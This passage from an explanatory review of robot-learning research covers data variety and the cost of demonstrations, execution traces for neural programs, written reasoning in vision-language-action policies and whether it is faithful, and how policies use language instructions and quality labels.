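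Prompting by demonstration depends even more on variety. With a fixed number of drawing demonstrations, Patel and colleagues got better results when they included more drawings and fewer demonstrations of each. The error on new drawings kept falling until the training set contained about 1,000 different drawings.

They also trained a policy on only three ways of folding a sweater. When the prompt showed a fold from the bottom up, the robot did it correctly in 15 of 25 attempts. In the other ten, it competently performed all or part of a different fold. A policy that received a written instruction succeeded all 25 times. With so few tasks, the prompt's extra detail about positions and timing seems to have obscured which fold the person wanted.

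Useful variety can come from sources other than the same robot. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues added other kinds of data to 523 hours of recordings covering 403 tasks, then compared 89 policies in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts. Ordinary images with text, written descriptions of robot movements, and recordings from other robots all improved results on unfamiliar tasks and under changed lighting, textures or camera settings. None significantly changed performance on familiar tasks.

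Adding all the useful kinds of data raised success on unfamiliar simulated tasks to 72.6%. These tasks required new skills but used familiar objects and surroundings, so they were easier than working in an unfamiliar kitchen. After 200 demonstrations of each of three long real-world tasks, the model trained on the combined data completed 90.2% of the work on average. A model trained on only the original robot data often failed at precise movements, such as putting a cap on a bottle.

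### What robot data cost

*DemoFoundry* (2026) puts the cost of teleoperation at $290 per usable hour, including processing, or $2.42 for a 30-second demonstration. At that rate, the 2,000 demonstrations that took Skild AI's language policy to 86% would cost about $4,800 if each lasted 30 seconds, but almost $97,000 if each lasted ten minutes. Collecting 100,000 usable hours would cost $29 million. A large company can afford that, but few households could pay for 2,000 demonstrations of a chore in their own kitchen.

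Cheaper data have other drawbacks. According to Skild AI, first-person video of people is varied and easy to collect but differs most from what a robot senses and does. Hand-held grippers are a compromise, and simulation is easy to scale but offers little variety. The company spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collection, because noisy data can make a model worse.

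*Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban et al., 2026) argues that these costs point to a deeper problem. Someone has to physically perform every robot demonstration, the recorded actions fit one particular robot body, and failures can break things. Videos of people doing useful work are plentiful, but they contain no robot commands, forces or scores.

They name four missing components. The first would turn raw recordings into labels for contacts, the state of objects, stages of the task, and success or failure. For a person putting a cup on a tray, the robot needs to know more than a caption provides, including when the hand touched the cup, how the cup was standing, and whether each movement brought it closer to the tray. The second component would translate human movements for different robot bodies while preserving their effect on the objects. The third is a model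 that predicts the physical results of actions, including contact, force and stability. The fourth would feed failures and corrections from working robots back into training. In their abstract, the fourth is instead a way to judge progress and success from video and language.

Some newer evidence weakens this argument. S1 can watch a person and act with a different body, so a large model can learn at least part of the second component from examples. The data supply has also grown. DROID, a public collection that Karcini and colleagues describe, contains 350 hours, while Generalist's earlier model trained on over 1,400 times as much.

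The co-training study partly supports Karcini and colleagues. Lin and colleagues compressed the movements in human videos into action-like codes, which helped only when robot data were scarce. They also had a vision-language model describe the videos in words, and these descriptions improved results on unfamiliar tasks. So labels did make the videos more useful, but they were ordinary sentences, not the detailed physical labels that Karcini and colleagues want.

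Vedder agrees with Karcini and colleagues that current demonstrations won't be enough, and both want robots to learn from more than copying. Simulation can already supply some training data more cheaply. *DemoFoundry* describes generating demonstrations in simulation and using a video model to make the scenes look real. Training π0.5 on 200 of these demonstrations per task, instead of 25, raised its average success rate on three real tasks from 42.2% to 85.6%. But π0.5 was still learning by imitation, so this result doesn't test Vedder's plan to have robots practice in simulation.

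That plan also needs a score for every attempt. A mathematics problem has an answer to compare against, and a program can check whether a mug is upright on a tray. Karcini and colleagues note that in many simulated benchmarks, the designer has already decided what counts as success. If the owner would have preferred the mug on the windowsill, practice would only make the robot better at putting it in the wrong place.

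### Gaps, shortcuts and goals

Experiments support the claim that more data can fill gaps in coverage. ACT learned to find balls across the table, and the co-trained models coped better with new lighting. The evidence on recovery from mistakes is weaker. Skild AI reports that S1 often tries again after a failure, even on unfamiliar tasks and without data collected to teach this, but the company gives examples rather than a success rate. Large collections probably contain many fumbles and corrections, which would explain the retries. More recordings of flawless work would help less, because in the worst cases described earlier, reducing copying errors only delays failure.

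Extra demonstrations do little to correct a misleading pattern that appears in all of them. Cowling's recordings tested this by accident, because most began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy trained on these recordings failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. It froze in all 20 attempts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 18 of 20 when trained on 200. Cowling then cut the pause from the same recordings and used them to train the policies in the table above, which froze in only 15 of 150 attempts.

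The test isn't conclusive, because Cowling ran the two versions on different days and two later models trained with the pause started in most attempts. Action chunks longer than the pause might prevent freezing. This fits ACT, which predicted 3.3 seconds ahead and never froze, but π0.5 predicted only half as far ahead and never froze either. Earlier training on other robots doesn't explain why π0.5 didn't freeze, since SmolVLA had it too and froze in 94 of 200 attempts.

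By the same reasoning, more recordings with the mug to the left of the laptop wouldn't teach a robot to look for the mug. Recordings from other desks could help if the model applies what it learned from them to this one. This is an inference from the results on variety, and these experiments didn't test it with a planted shortcut.

Even a large number of demonstrations can leave a person's goal unclear, because people with different goals can make identical recordings. Recordings of the same person in different situations would help, but a large collection pooled from thousands of people may contain only one recording of each person.

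Large models can still make good guesses about what people usually want. After S1 was shown someone filling a glass, it only topped up one that was already nearly full. In another demonstration, the person dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but S1 lowered its egg under control. Skild AI concludes that S1 treats the demonstration as a goal rather than a path to copy. However, these are selected examples, and most people would want to avoid the mess with the egg. The benchmarks scored whether steps succeeded, so they don't show what S1 does when two reasonable goals fit the same demonstration.

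A model can also go beyond what the person demonstrated. Generalist lightly trained some models only to put a single block into a single bowl. When given more blocks, the models sometimes sorted them by colour or category. Generalist considers this a form of physical common sense. Some owners would be pleased to find their things sorted, but others may have had a reason for the original arrangement.

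## What does a record of the steps and reasons behind a task add?

More recordings of the same movements rarely show why people made them. Another approach is to add information to each existing recording. For the mug, someone could write down the steps (grasp the mug, carry it around the laptop, set it on the tray) and the reasons, such as that the mug is kept upright because it is full. A task trace is a record of this kind, linking a task to its individual actions through steps, subgoals or reasons.

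### Learning addition from its steps

The idea comes partly from research on teaching neural networks to run simple programs. Most of that research used input-output pairs, such as an addition problem and its answer (96 + 125 = 221). In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) instead trained a network on execution traces, which also list every step of the calculation.

Their network works on a scratch pad with four rows: two for the numbers, one for carried digits and one for the answer. It has a pointer in each row and sees only the digits under the pointers. For 96 + 125, the trace runs like this:

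1. The main program, ADD, calls ADD1, which handles one column. In the right-hand column 6 + 5 = 11, so ADD1 writes 1 in the answer row and calls CARRY, which puts a 1 in the carry row, one column to the left.
2. ADD calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column to the left.
3. ADD1 runs again. Now 9 + 2 + 1 = 12, so it writes 2 and carries another 1, and LSHIFT moves the pointers again.
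4. In the last column 1 + 1 = 2, so ADD1 writes 2 and carries nothing. The answer row now holds 221.

The network learns to predict, at each step, which program to call next, which arguments to give it, and whether the current program has finished. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded values of all three, so this is still behaviour cloning, but with much more to copy than in an ordinary demonstration.

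The network trained on traces sorted lists of 20 digits almost perfectly after 8 examples, while an ordinary network trained on pairs of unsorted and sorted lists needed more than 250. When both were trained on lists of up to 20 digits, the one trained on traces could sort lists of up to about 60 digits, but the ordinary network failed beyond 25.

For addition, the advantage of traces was smaller than it first seemed. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the network with traces added correctly at every length that Reed and de Freitas tried, up to 3,000 digits. But an ordinary network trained without traces on twice as many examples worked for numbers of up to just over 2,000 digits, once they had lined up the digits so that it could read one column at a time and immediately output that column's digit of the answer. So part of the benefit of traces is that they bring together the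 information needed for each step, which can also be done in other ways.

On very long lists, the network with traces swept its pointers across the wrong number of places. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, fixed this kind of failure by changing only the traces. In the original trace for addition, ADD loops over the columns, whereas in theirs it handles one column, shifts the pointers and then calls itself to do the rest. Each call starts with a blank memory, so the network can't come to depend on the length of the problem. The new trace has the same written digits and pointer movements as the original, but groups them differently.

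A sorting network was trained on 100 traces of lists with at most two digits. With the original traces, it sorted 6.7% of lists of three digits and no lists of eight. With recursive traces, it sorted every list tested, up to 90 digits. When only the outermost program was recursive, it sorted 23% of lists of three digits. In quicksort, a different sorting method, four traces were enough for the recursive version to sort every test list, while the original version sorted 30% of lists of 20 digits.

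Recursion also let Cai and colleagues prove that the program works for inputs of any length. Each call can meet only a limited number of situations, so they could test all of them. Addition had already worked up to 5,000 digits without recursion, but nobody could guarantee that it would work at 5,001. Cai and colleagues note that this kind of proof isn't feasible when the inputs are images, because there are too many possible situations to test.

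### From sums to stacks of blocks

*Neural Task Programming* (Xu, Nair and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to robots. The system receives one demonstration of a new task, such as stacking blocks in a certain arrangement. The main program selects the part of the demonstration that shows the next pick-and-place and passes only that part to a lower program, which selects an even shorter part for picking up the block. The lowest level consists of three ready-made commands: move to an object, grip and release. A hand-written program generated the training traces by performing the tasks, so the correct breakdown of each task was always available.

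In one simulated test, the robot had to sort four kinds of object into four containers, which allows 256 assignments. Xu and colleagues trained it on four of these assignments and tested it on others. Its success rate stayed above 90% as the number of objects rose from 4 to 40, while the rate for a network that chose commands directly from the whole demonstration fell from about 40% to about 25%. On a real arm, the system completed 8 of 10 new sorting tasks and 18 of 20 new stacking tasks.

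They also tested recovery by having the simulator push the tower with a probability of 25% after each block, sometimes knocking it over. Success fell from 86.3% to 66.3% for the system without memory of its earlier steps, and from 88.4% to 42.2% for a version with that memory. The version without memory had to choose each step from the blocks' current positions, so it handled a fallen tower like any other arrangement.

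These traces helped the robot choose its steps, but the ready-made commands produced its movements. In the real-robot tests, the system also received the positions of the objects instead of raw images. ALOHA would not have learned how to pry open a condiment cup from knowing that "open the lid" comes after "pick up the cup".

Somebody also has to supply the traces. Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, showed that tests of success can replace them. The user lists the programs to learn, says which programs may call which, and writes tests of whether each program may start and whether it has succeeded. The network then tries sequences of steps, searching ahead through possible continuations, and receives a reward of 1 if the final state passes the test and 0 otherwise.

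After training on lists of up to seven numbers, this system sorted 95% of lists of 60 when it could search ahead while sorting, but only 40% when it could not. It also needed its subprograms, since a version without them, trained on lists of up to four numbers, sorted just 10% of lists of five. So people no longer have to show how to do each step, but they still have to divide the task into steps and write a test for each one. The method also requires many attempts, which are much harder to make with mugs of coffee than with lists of numbers.

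### Thinking aloud

Household tasks rarely come with a program that lists their steps, but people can describe what they are doing in words. In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) proposed learning from people who think aloud as they act. One part of their network learns to produce the next thought, and another learns to choose an action given that thought. They tested this in a simulated grid world, using thoughts generated by a program that solved the tasks. The network learned faster than one trained by plain behaviour cloning, and its advantage grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks.

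*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) brought written reasoning to VLAs on real robots. Before acting, the model divides the task into subtasks, gives the positions of the relevant objects and the gripper in the image, and decides on the next movement. It outperformed OpenVLA, a policy built from the same vision-language model and the same robot data, which suggests that the reasoning text made the difference. It also outperformed RT-2-X, which was seven times larger and had trained on ten more robot datasets. A version that wrote only a plan, without the positions of the objects and the gripper, did significantly worse.

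A person can also correct such text while the robot works. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) notes that rewriting it once per attempt, using human feedback, raised success on Zawalski and colleagues' hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. This shows that the text can steer the robot, but not that the model's own reasons are good, because the corrections added knowledge that the model lacked.

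### Adding reasons to old recordings

Few people narrate their work while steering a robot, so large collections of robot data contain hardly any reasons for the robot's actions. ARC, a method from October 2026, has other AI models write those reasons afterwards. In *PARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied it to the public DROID recordings without making new ones.

To label the recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro first receives the instruction and the video from the robot's wrist camera, writes a detailed account of what happens, and selects the important moments, about 16 per recording. GPT-5.5 then lists facts about each moment, called state checks, such as whether the gripper is open. Finally, it combines the instruction, the account, the image and the state checks into a paragraph for the action chunk that begins at that moment. The paragraph covers the current situation, why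 it matters, what could happen next, the effect the robot should produce, the action that would produce it, what to avoid, and whether the task is complete.

In one recording, a person has the robot put a marker in a pot. For the moment 3.67 seconds in, GPT-5.5 wrote that the gripper was lining up with the marker, which the robot needed to grasp before lifting. It also wrote that the robot should keep aligning carefully, because moving too far sideways or closing the gripper too early could push the marker away. In total, the two models labelled about 75,000 recordings and 1.2 million moments.

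The state checks give GPT-5.5 more definite information than a single image, but they are also a model's descriptions, not measurements. The instructions tell Gemini to look for failed grasps and accidental dragging and to say when something is hard to see, and they forbid GPT-5.5 to use later images. Mistakes can still get through, and no human checked each of the 1.2 million labels. In the marker example, GPT-5.5 first described the marker as standing upright, then as lying on the table, then as upright again when the gripper touched it, though that may only be loose wording.

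Puthumanaillam and colleagues used the labels to train two existing models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which predicts future images together with actions. Both still learned to reproduce the recorded actions by flow matching, but they received the paragraph as well as the images and the instruction.

At first, π0.5 mostly ignored the paragraph. Its predicted actions changed little even when the text contradicted the recording, presumably because the image and the instruction were usually enough to predict the action. The researchers therefore replaced about 5% of the paragraphs with contradictory ones, such as an order not to grasp the target, and penalized π0.5 if it still produced the recorded action. If $d$ is the average distance between the predicted and the recorded action, on a normalized scale, the penalty is

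$$\max(0,\; 0.3 - d)^2$$

A prediction at a distance of 0.1 receives a penalty of 0.04, and a prediction beyond 0.3 receives none. The penalty teaches π0.5 that different text should lead to different actions, but not which action would be right, because nobody recorded the right one. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy has a language component four times as large and responded to contradictory text without the penalty.

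While the robot is working, a separate vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes the paragraphs of reasons for both policies from the current camera images. The policies were less reliable at writing these paragraphs than at using them.

### How much ARC helps

RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated tasks, and each task's instruction has a vague, a default and a specific wording. The researchers ran every task ten times with each wording. MolmoSpaces is another simulated benchmark, with nine kinds of task. Neither policy was trained on either benchmark.

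| Success rate | π0.5 | π0.5 with ARC | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120, vague | 15.2% | 45.1% | 20.6% | 44.9% |
| RoboLab-120, default | 28.0% | 45.3% | 36.8% | 48.8% |
| RoboLab-120, specific | 28.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% | 51.2% |
| MolmoSpaces | 17.8% | 45.0% | 39.0% | 57.6% |

The gain on real robots was far larger. According to the *ARC* project page, the success rate of π0.5 rose from 9.5% without ARC to 91.7% with it, or from 8 to 77 successes in 84 attempts (three at each of 28 tasks).

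The researchers chose those tasks because they require reasoning. In some, the robot has to work out which object the instruction means, such as the second tallest one. Others involve many steps, such as reversing the order of three stacked blocks. Still others require the robot to find a hidden object, such as one behind a carton, or to follow an instruction with an exception, such as putting all the fruit except the orange in a bowl.

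The comparison on these tasks is somewhat lopsided because plain π0.5 receives only the instruction, while the ARC version also uses Qwen, a much larger model that can work out which object is second tallest. The result shows that the whole system works very well, but not how much of the improvement comes from training on reasons.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues included a control for this. GPT-5.5 split the task into at most 12 subtasks and gave them one at a time to an unmodified π0.5. They conclude from their comparisons that extra language brings limited improvement without the right structure. But the control was handicapped because π0.5 had no extra training on the subtasks, GPT-5.5 never revised its plan, and the system skipped failed steps instead of retrying them. The system also gave π0.5 instructions that involved a single object or a hidden one unchanged, so π0.5 still had to identify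 the second tallest object by itself. A fairer control would let Qwen name the right object in an ordinary instruction and update that instruction as the task progressed.

The simulated results partly address this objection. ARC still added about 17 percentage points to the success rate of π0.5 when the instructions were specific about what to do. Working out vague instructions probably explains much of the 30-point gain with vague wording, but it is unlikely to explain all of the gain with specific wording.

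Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement either. Cosmos3-Nano-Policy trained with reasons reached the same success rate as a version trained with instructions but no reasons, after about 4.3 times fewer updates, and then kept improving. The researchers also trained separate versions of π0.5 on parts of the paragraph. Performance fell when they left out the recommended action, so that the policy had to work out how to achieve the intended effect. It also fell when they kept only the action, which gave the policy a command without the circumstances that make it appropriate.

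Training π0.5 took fairly little compute. It ran for 30,000 updates with 8 examples each, and these 240,000 examples covered at most a fifth of the labelled moments. Training Cosmos3-Nano-Policy took more than six days on 128 GPUs.

### Whose reasons are they?

In the addition and block-stacking experiments, a program generated both the actions and the trace, so the trace was a record of what produced the actions. The operators who made the DROID recordings left no such record, so GPT-5.5 could only infer a plausible reason from the instruction, the images and Gemini's account of the whole video.

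When the reason for a step is physical, it often hardly matters whether the operator had it in mind. A robot must grasp a marker before lifting it, whatever the operator was thinking. If GPT-5.5 watched somebody carry coffee around a laptop, it could write that a spill could damage the electronics, and that would be true and useful even if the person had gone around the laptop out of habit.

Recording the reason for an action matters more when the reason is personal. A recording of someone putting a mug at the left end of a desk doesn't show whether they are left-handed or want it away from the laptop, so the label is a guess based on what people usually want. Asking people to explain themselves as they work, as Hu and Clune suggest, would capture some of these reasons, though people don't always know or mention why they do things.

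Labels written afterwards can also make an accident look deliberate. If the operator accidentally bumps the marker and it rolls closer to the pot, a model that has seen the successful ending may describe the bump as a useful push. Asking Gemini to describe unintended contacts, as ARC does, should reduce this risk, but only the operator could confirm what was intended.

### Does the written reason drive the action?

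A robot could also write a sensible reason but choose its action in some other way. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action; reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

The clearest way to find out whether text guides a robot is to change the text and see whether the robot behaves differently. Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a short piece of reasoning before every ten actions. They used ten simulated tasks in the same scene, so only language determines what the robot should do. They created wrong texts by replacing the names of objects, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts for each combination of instruction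 and reasoning.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Drop in success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| correct | wrong | 20.8 |
| wrong | correct | 38.0 |
| wrong | written by the policy from the wrong instruction | 85.8 |

When the instruction was wrong, supplying the correct reasoning restored 47.8 of the 85.8 points of success lost. Success remained 38 points below normal, while Trinh and colleagues had expected a gap of 5 to 15. All ten tasks improved, so the reasoning text clearly influences the robot's actions. But success fell further with a wrong instruction and correct reasoning than with a correct instruction and without correct reasoning, which suggests that DeepThinkVLA relies more on the instruction than on its own reasoning.

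These figures come from tasks chosen because language matters most in them. Wrong reasoning did less harm in three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal. The effect also varies by policy. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment that gave another policy, GraspVLA, an instruction for one task and reasoning for a different one. GraspVLA completed the task described in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

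π0.5 was at the other extreme before the penalty for ignoring contradictory text. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also trained it on reasoning in the style of Zawalski and colleagues and on labels for the current subtask. In both cases, the part of the network that generates movements gave little weight to the text and a lot to the images. They point out that these weights don't prove what caused an action. Still, they suggest a shortcut like those in causal confusion, except that here the policy relies on the picture and neglects the reason. With ARC's paragraphs, the text received much more weight.

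Foutter and colleagues found a similar separation in Alpamayo, a driving model that explains its decisions. They compared a version trained on demonstrations with one that had also practised and been rewarded for, among other things, driving closer to the expert's path. On 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether each version's explanation fitted the scene. Practice often brought the path closer to the expert's even when the explanation was no better. The evidence is indirect, since nobody altered the explanations, but it shows that driving can improve without better explanations.

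A mismatch between text and action can also arise later, when the robot carries out its plan. A robot may write "grasp the mug by the handle", try to do so and miss. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the faithfulness gap for robots as the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow it, and presents a method for comparing the two while the robot runs.

Foutter and colleagues instead tried to reduce the gap during training. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge whether the description matches the scene, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the decision and the path follow from the justification. They rewarded the driving model for passing these checks. The driving model scored 4% higher on faithfulness than a policy rewarded only for matching its words to its actions, and 18% higher than one rewarded only for an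 accurate path. In images edited to show rare events, it responded to the change 1.6 times as well as a leading existing policy.

The checks can catch contradictions, but they can't prove that a reason caused the action, as the researchers acknowledge. A policy could produce a consistent explanation and still choose its path without using that text. Suppose a car gives a fallen tree blocking the road as its reason for changing lanes. Removing the tree from the image and seeing whether the car stays in its lane would test that explanation.

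Learning to write out reasons might help a robot even when the written reasons don't drive its actions. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) found that learning to generate reasoning gave VLAs better internal representations, and that reading the reasoning helped them use those representations. They also developed policies that trained on reasoning but didn't generate it in use, and these still did considerably better than policies never trained on it. To write that the gripper is left of the mug, a network has to locate both, and it can still use that skill when it no longer writes its reasoning.

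This complicates the case for using reasons to understand a robot, because better performance after training on reasons doesn't show that they explain its behaviour. If the text does drive the action, mistakes in the text also cause mistakes in movement, which Puthumanaillam and colleagues list as a limitation of ARC. For example, if Qwen mistakes a loose grip for a secure one, the policy is more likely to carry on as if the robot held the object.

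### What the extra text costs

A robot moves haltingly if it must wait to write out its reasoning. The policies by Chen and colleagues that skip this reasoning during operation run about three times as fast as ordinary robot reasoning, but they produce no text that a person could read and correct.

ARC keeps the text and writes it in the background. The robot acts in one-second chunks of 15 actions. At the start of each chunk, the policy uses the latest paragraph that has passed a format and length check. This adds only about 10 milliseconds to the control loop, but running Qwen requires a separate computer with its own GPU.

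The delay means the policy can act on outdated information. In one of the researchers' real-robot runs, Qwen supplied a new paragraph about once a second. If a paragraph is already a second old when a chunk begins, it is two seconds old by the end. By then, a mug that started to slip could be on the floor while the policy is still working from a paragraph about carrying it to the tray. The format and length check would not catch this, because an outdated paragraph can still have the right form.

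Reasons can also save some computing. With ARC, π0.5 needed only one step of flow matching to come within 0.4 percentage points of the original ten-step version. Puthumanaillam and colleagues suggest that a stated effect leaves fewer plausible movements to choose from. Using fewer steps speeds up generating actions, but it doesn't make Qwen write any faster.

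## What does language add, and do robots heed it?

Other AI models wrote the reasons in ARC's training data. The people who live with a robot are more likely to give it an instruction, such as "keep the mug away from the laptop". No recording at the original desk could show that this was why the mug always ended up on the far left. But the instruction helps only if the policy connects the words to the right objects and the words affect its movements. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that many policies don't do this reliably.

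### From a sentence to an action

A policy that takes instructions learns from examples, each with an observation $o$, an instruction $\ell$ and an action $a$, and training maximizes the average of $\log \pi(a \mid o, \ell)$. This is still behaviour cloning with one more input. In a VLA, software splits the instruction into short pieces and the camera images into small patches, then turns each piece and patch into a list of numbers. The network then mixes information between these lists, so the numbers for a patch showing a mug can reflect that the instruction mentions one.

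Grounding means tying words to the objects, places and movements they refer to. To follow "put the mug to the left of the laptop", the policy has to find both objects in the current image, work out which side is left, and move the mug there. The training objective depends only on the actions the policy outputs, so a policy that uses the words in some other way gets the same score if it predicts the recorded actions equally well.

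When grounding works, one sentence can resolve an ambiguity that a hundred recordings can't. The recordings were consistent with wanting the mug on the left and with wanting it away from the laptop. The instruction "keep it away from the laptop" rules out the first interpretation, but it doesn't specify how far away the mug must be or whether the rule applies when the mug is empty.

### Telling a reward learner what matters

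*Masked IRL* uses instructions to help a robot infer a reward function. In its experiments, an arm carries a coffee mug to a goal in a space with a table, a laptop and a person. The state is 19 numbers giving the positions and rotations of the gripper, the objects and the person. A single curved path around the laptop could mean somebody wants the mug near them, wants it away from the laptop, or just likes curved paths.

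A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the computer adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes any change in the learned reward $r$:

$$\sum_j (1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell)-r(s\mid \ell)\,\big|$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, $s$ is the state, and $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with noise added to number $j$. If the instruction is about the laptop, and shifting the table changes the reward from 5 to 3, the penalty is 2. With a penalty, the demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mark from GPT-4o. A simpler method sets every number marked irrelevant to zero, so a wrong mark permanently removes information.

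People also give incomplete instructions, such as "stay away". For these, GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. If the demonstration takes a longer path to avoid the table, GPT-5 can complete the instruction as "stay away from the table". If several readings fit, it returns all of them as training examples.

The simulated preferences combined five features, each of which a person could like, dislike or not care about. The learned reward was tested on picking the better of two paths. A simpler method, which only gave the reward function the instruction as an input, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. In a test where only one feature mattered at a time, GPT-5's completions of ambiguous instructions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Two experts also recorded 1,200 demonstrations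 by guiding a real robot arm by hand. On that arm, the path chosen with the learned reward fell short of the best available path by 44.8% less than with the simpler method. But the experts were demonstrating assigned preferences, and ordinary owners may show and describe their own less clearly.

The marks alone don't show whether the mug should be on the left or just away from the laptop, because both preferences depend on the positions of the same two objects. The reward function has to learn the difference from the wording, using demonstrations of other preferences.

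### Labels for good and bad attempts

An instruction usually covers what to do but not how well to do it. The prompts for π0.7, Physical Intelligence's model from April 2026, cover both. Ai and colleagues give an example prompt that contains the task "peel vegetables", the subtask "pick up the peeler", a speed of 8,000 steps, a quality of 5 out of 5, no mistake, and the type of motor command. A prompt can also contain subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later.

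The speed label is the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. Training randomly omits parts of the prompt, so the model also works when some are missing.

Suppose half the recordings of the mug task are smooth and half spill coffee. If $q$ is the quality of a recording, a policy without labels learns the mixture

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_q p(q\mid o)\,\pi(a\mid o,q)$$

Without quality labels, π0.7 would be clumsy about half the time, even if flow matching kept it from averaging the smooth and clumsy movements. With labels, it learns a separate action distribution $\pi(a\mid o,q)$ for each quality $q$. When they run the robot, Ai and colleagues always ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings exceed.

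Poor recordings are worth keeping because they show situations that never arise in flawless demonstrations. People mark mistakes by segment, so they can label a fumble as a mistake without labeling the recovery that follows as one. In principle, the model can then learn how to recover from a fumble without imitating the fumble itself.

The training data also include attempts by earlier robot models, some of which had specialized in one task through practice. π0.7 performed about as well as these specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It completed more boxes per hour than they did, and more items in the harder laundry test. Removing either the labels or the earlier models' attempts made it worse on all of these tasks, mainly by reducing its successes per hour.

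A more controlled test used people's recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts, ranked by quality and speed. Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and on all of them, each with and without labels. Adding poorer recordings could make the model worse when it was trained without labels, but the model trained with labels kept improving even as the average quality of its data fell. They also found that removing the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

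### Coaching, and a robot that had never folded

π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to. But a person could talk it through the job with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", and it followed them much better than earlier models did. Ai and colleagues then trained a second model to give these instructions itself, based on the camera images. On five new tasks, this roughly matched live coaching without any new teleoperation.

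The coaching supplied the order of the steps, while the movements came from other training data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell exactly how new these tasks were, because the training data is huge and includes similar appliances in videos of people and in outside datasets.

π0.7 also folded shirts on a robot for which it had no laundry recordings. Most of the folding data came from a small, light two-armed robot, while the test robot had two much larger and heavier industrial arms. People operating the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the large one, π0.7 gripped from straight above, which suited those arms better. It succeeded in 80% of attempts and completed 85.6% of the task on average.

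Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours of experience, tried the same task on the same robot. With three attempts each and no practice beforehand, they succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task. So π0.7 roughly matched experts who were new to this robot.

Language only partly explains this result. The subgoal images, generated by a separate image model with 14 billion parameters, also improved the folding considerably. Overall, π0.7 succeeded 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, and often more than 90% of the time on familiar ones.

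### Many descriptions of one movement

Coaching depends on the policy understanding the coach's wording. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) described the same demonstrations at three levels: the whole task, its subtasks, and single movements such as "lift the apple". At each level they used four styles, including a terse command ("Put the apple in the bowl") and a conversational one ("Take the apple out of the cabinet and pop it into the bowl").

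All policies started from the same pretrained model and trained for 120,000 steps, so longer training can't explain the differences. Kim and colleagues measured the success rate on ten long tasks in RoboCasa 365, a simulated kitchen. Policies almost never complete the difficult household activities simulated in BEHAVIOR-1K, so the score there is the average share of goals reached. The instructions came either from a prepared plan, with a program that read the simulator's state and switched steps at the right time, or from Fable 5, an Anthropic model that planned from the starting images.

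| Language in training | RoboCasa, prepared plan | RoboCasa, Fable 5 | BEHAVIOR, prepared plan | BEHAVIOR, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks only | 40.6% | 38.1% | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Three levels | 45.6% | 44.0% | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Four styles | 42.5% | 40.6% | 16.0% | 10.3% |
| Levels and styles | 51.7% | 48.5% | 17.4% | 14.3% |

A policy given only the overall task throughout scored 16.9% on RoboCasa and 7.6% on BEHAVIOR, so breaking the task into subtasks made the largest difference on RoboCasa, where the combined descriptions added another 11 percentage points with the prepared plan. Each RoboCasa figure comes from 480 attempts, so chance could easily shift it by two points. The gain from combining levels and styles is too large to be explained by chance, but the gap between using levels alone and styles alone could be.

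Training on all three levels also helped the policy obey simple movement commands. It followed "move the arm down" 78% of the time, up from 11%, and "move the arm back" 44% of the time, up from 3%. Rewording Fable 5's instructions lowered success by 4.2 percentage points for the subtask-only policy but by only 0.9 for the policy trained with levels and styles.

Kim and colleagues also had a real robot build a crossword from letter cubes, with GPT-6 Astra giving the instructions. When they banned the names of the board's squares, Astra had to give instructions like "put the cube to the left of the B cube". The richer descriptions doubled the average score from 2.8 to 5.6. Each correctly placed cube and each valid word earned two points, so the robot still averaged fewer than three such successes in an hour.

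### Changing the words

A policy that follows a wide range of instructions in training may not need the words. LIBERO, the most common simulated test for VLAs, can't show whether it does, because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for tiny shifts in object positions. Two extended versions appeared in October 2025 to address this.

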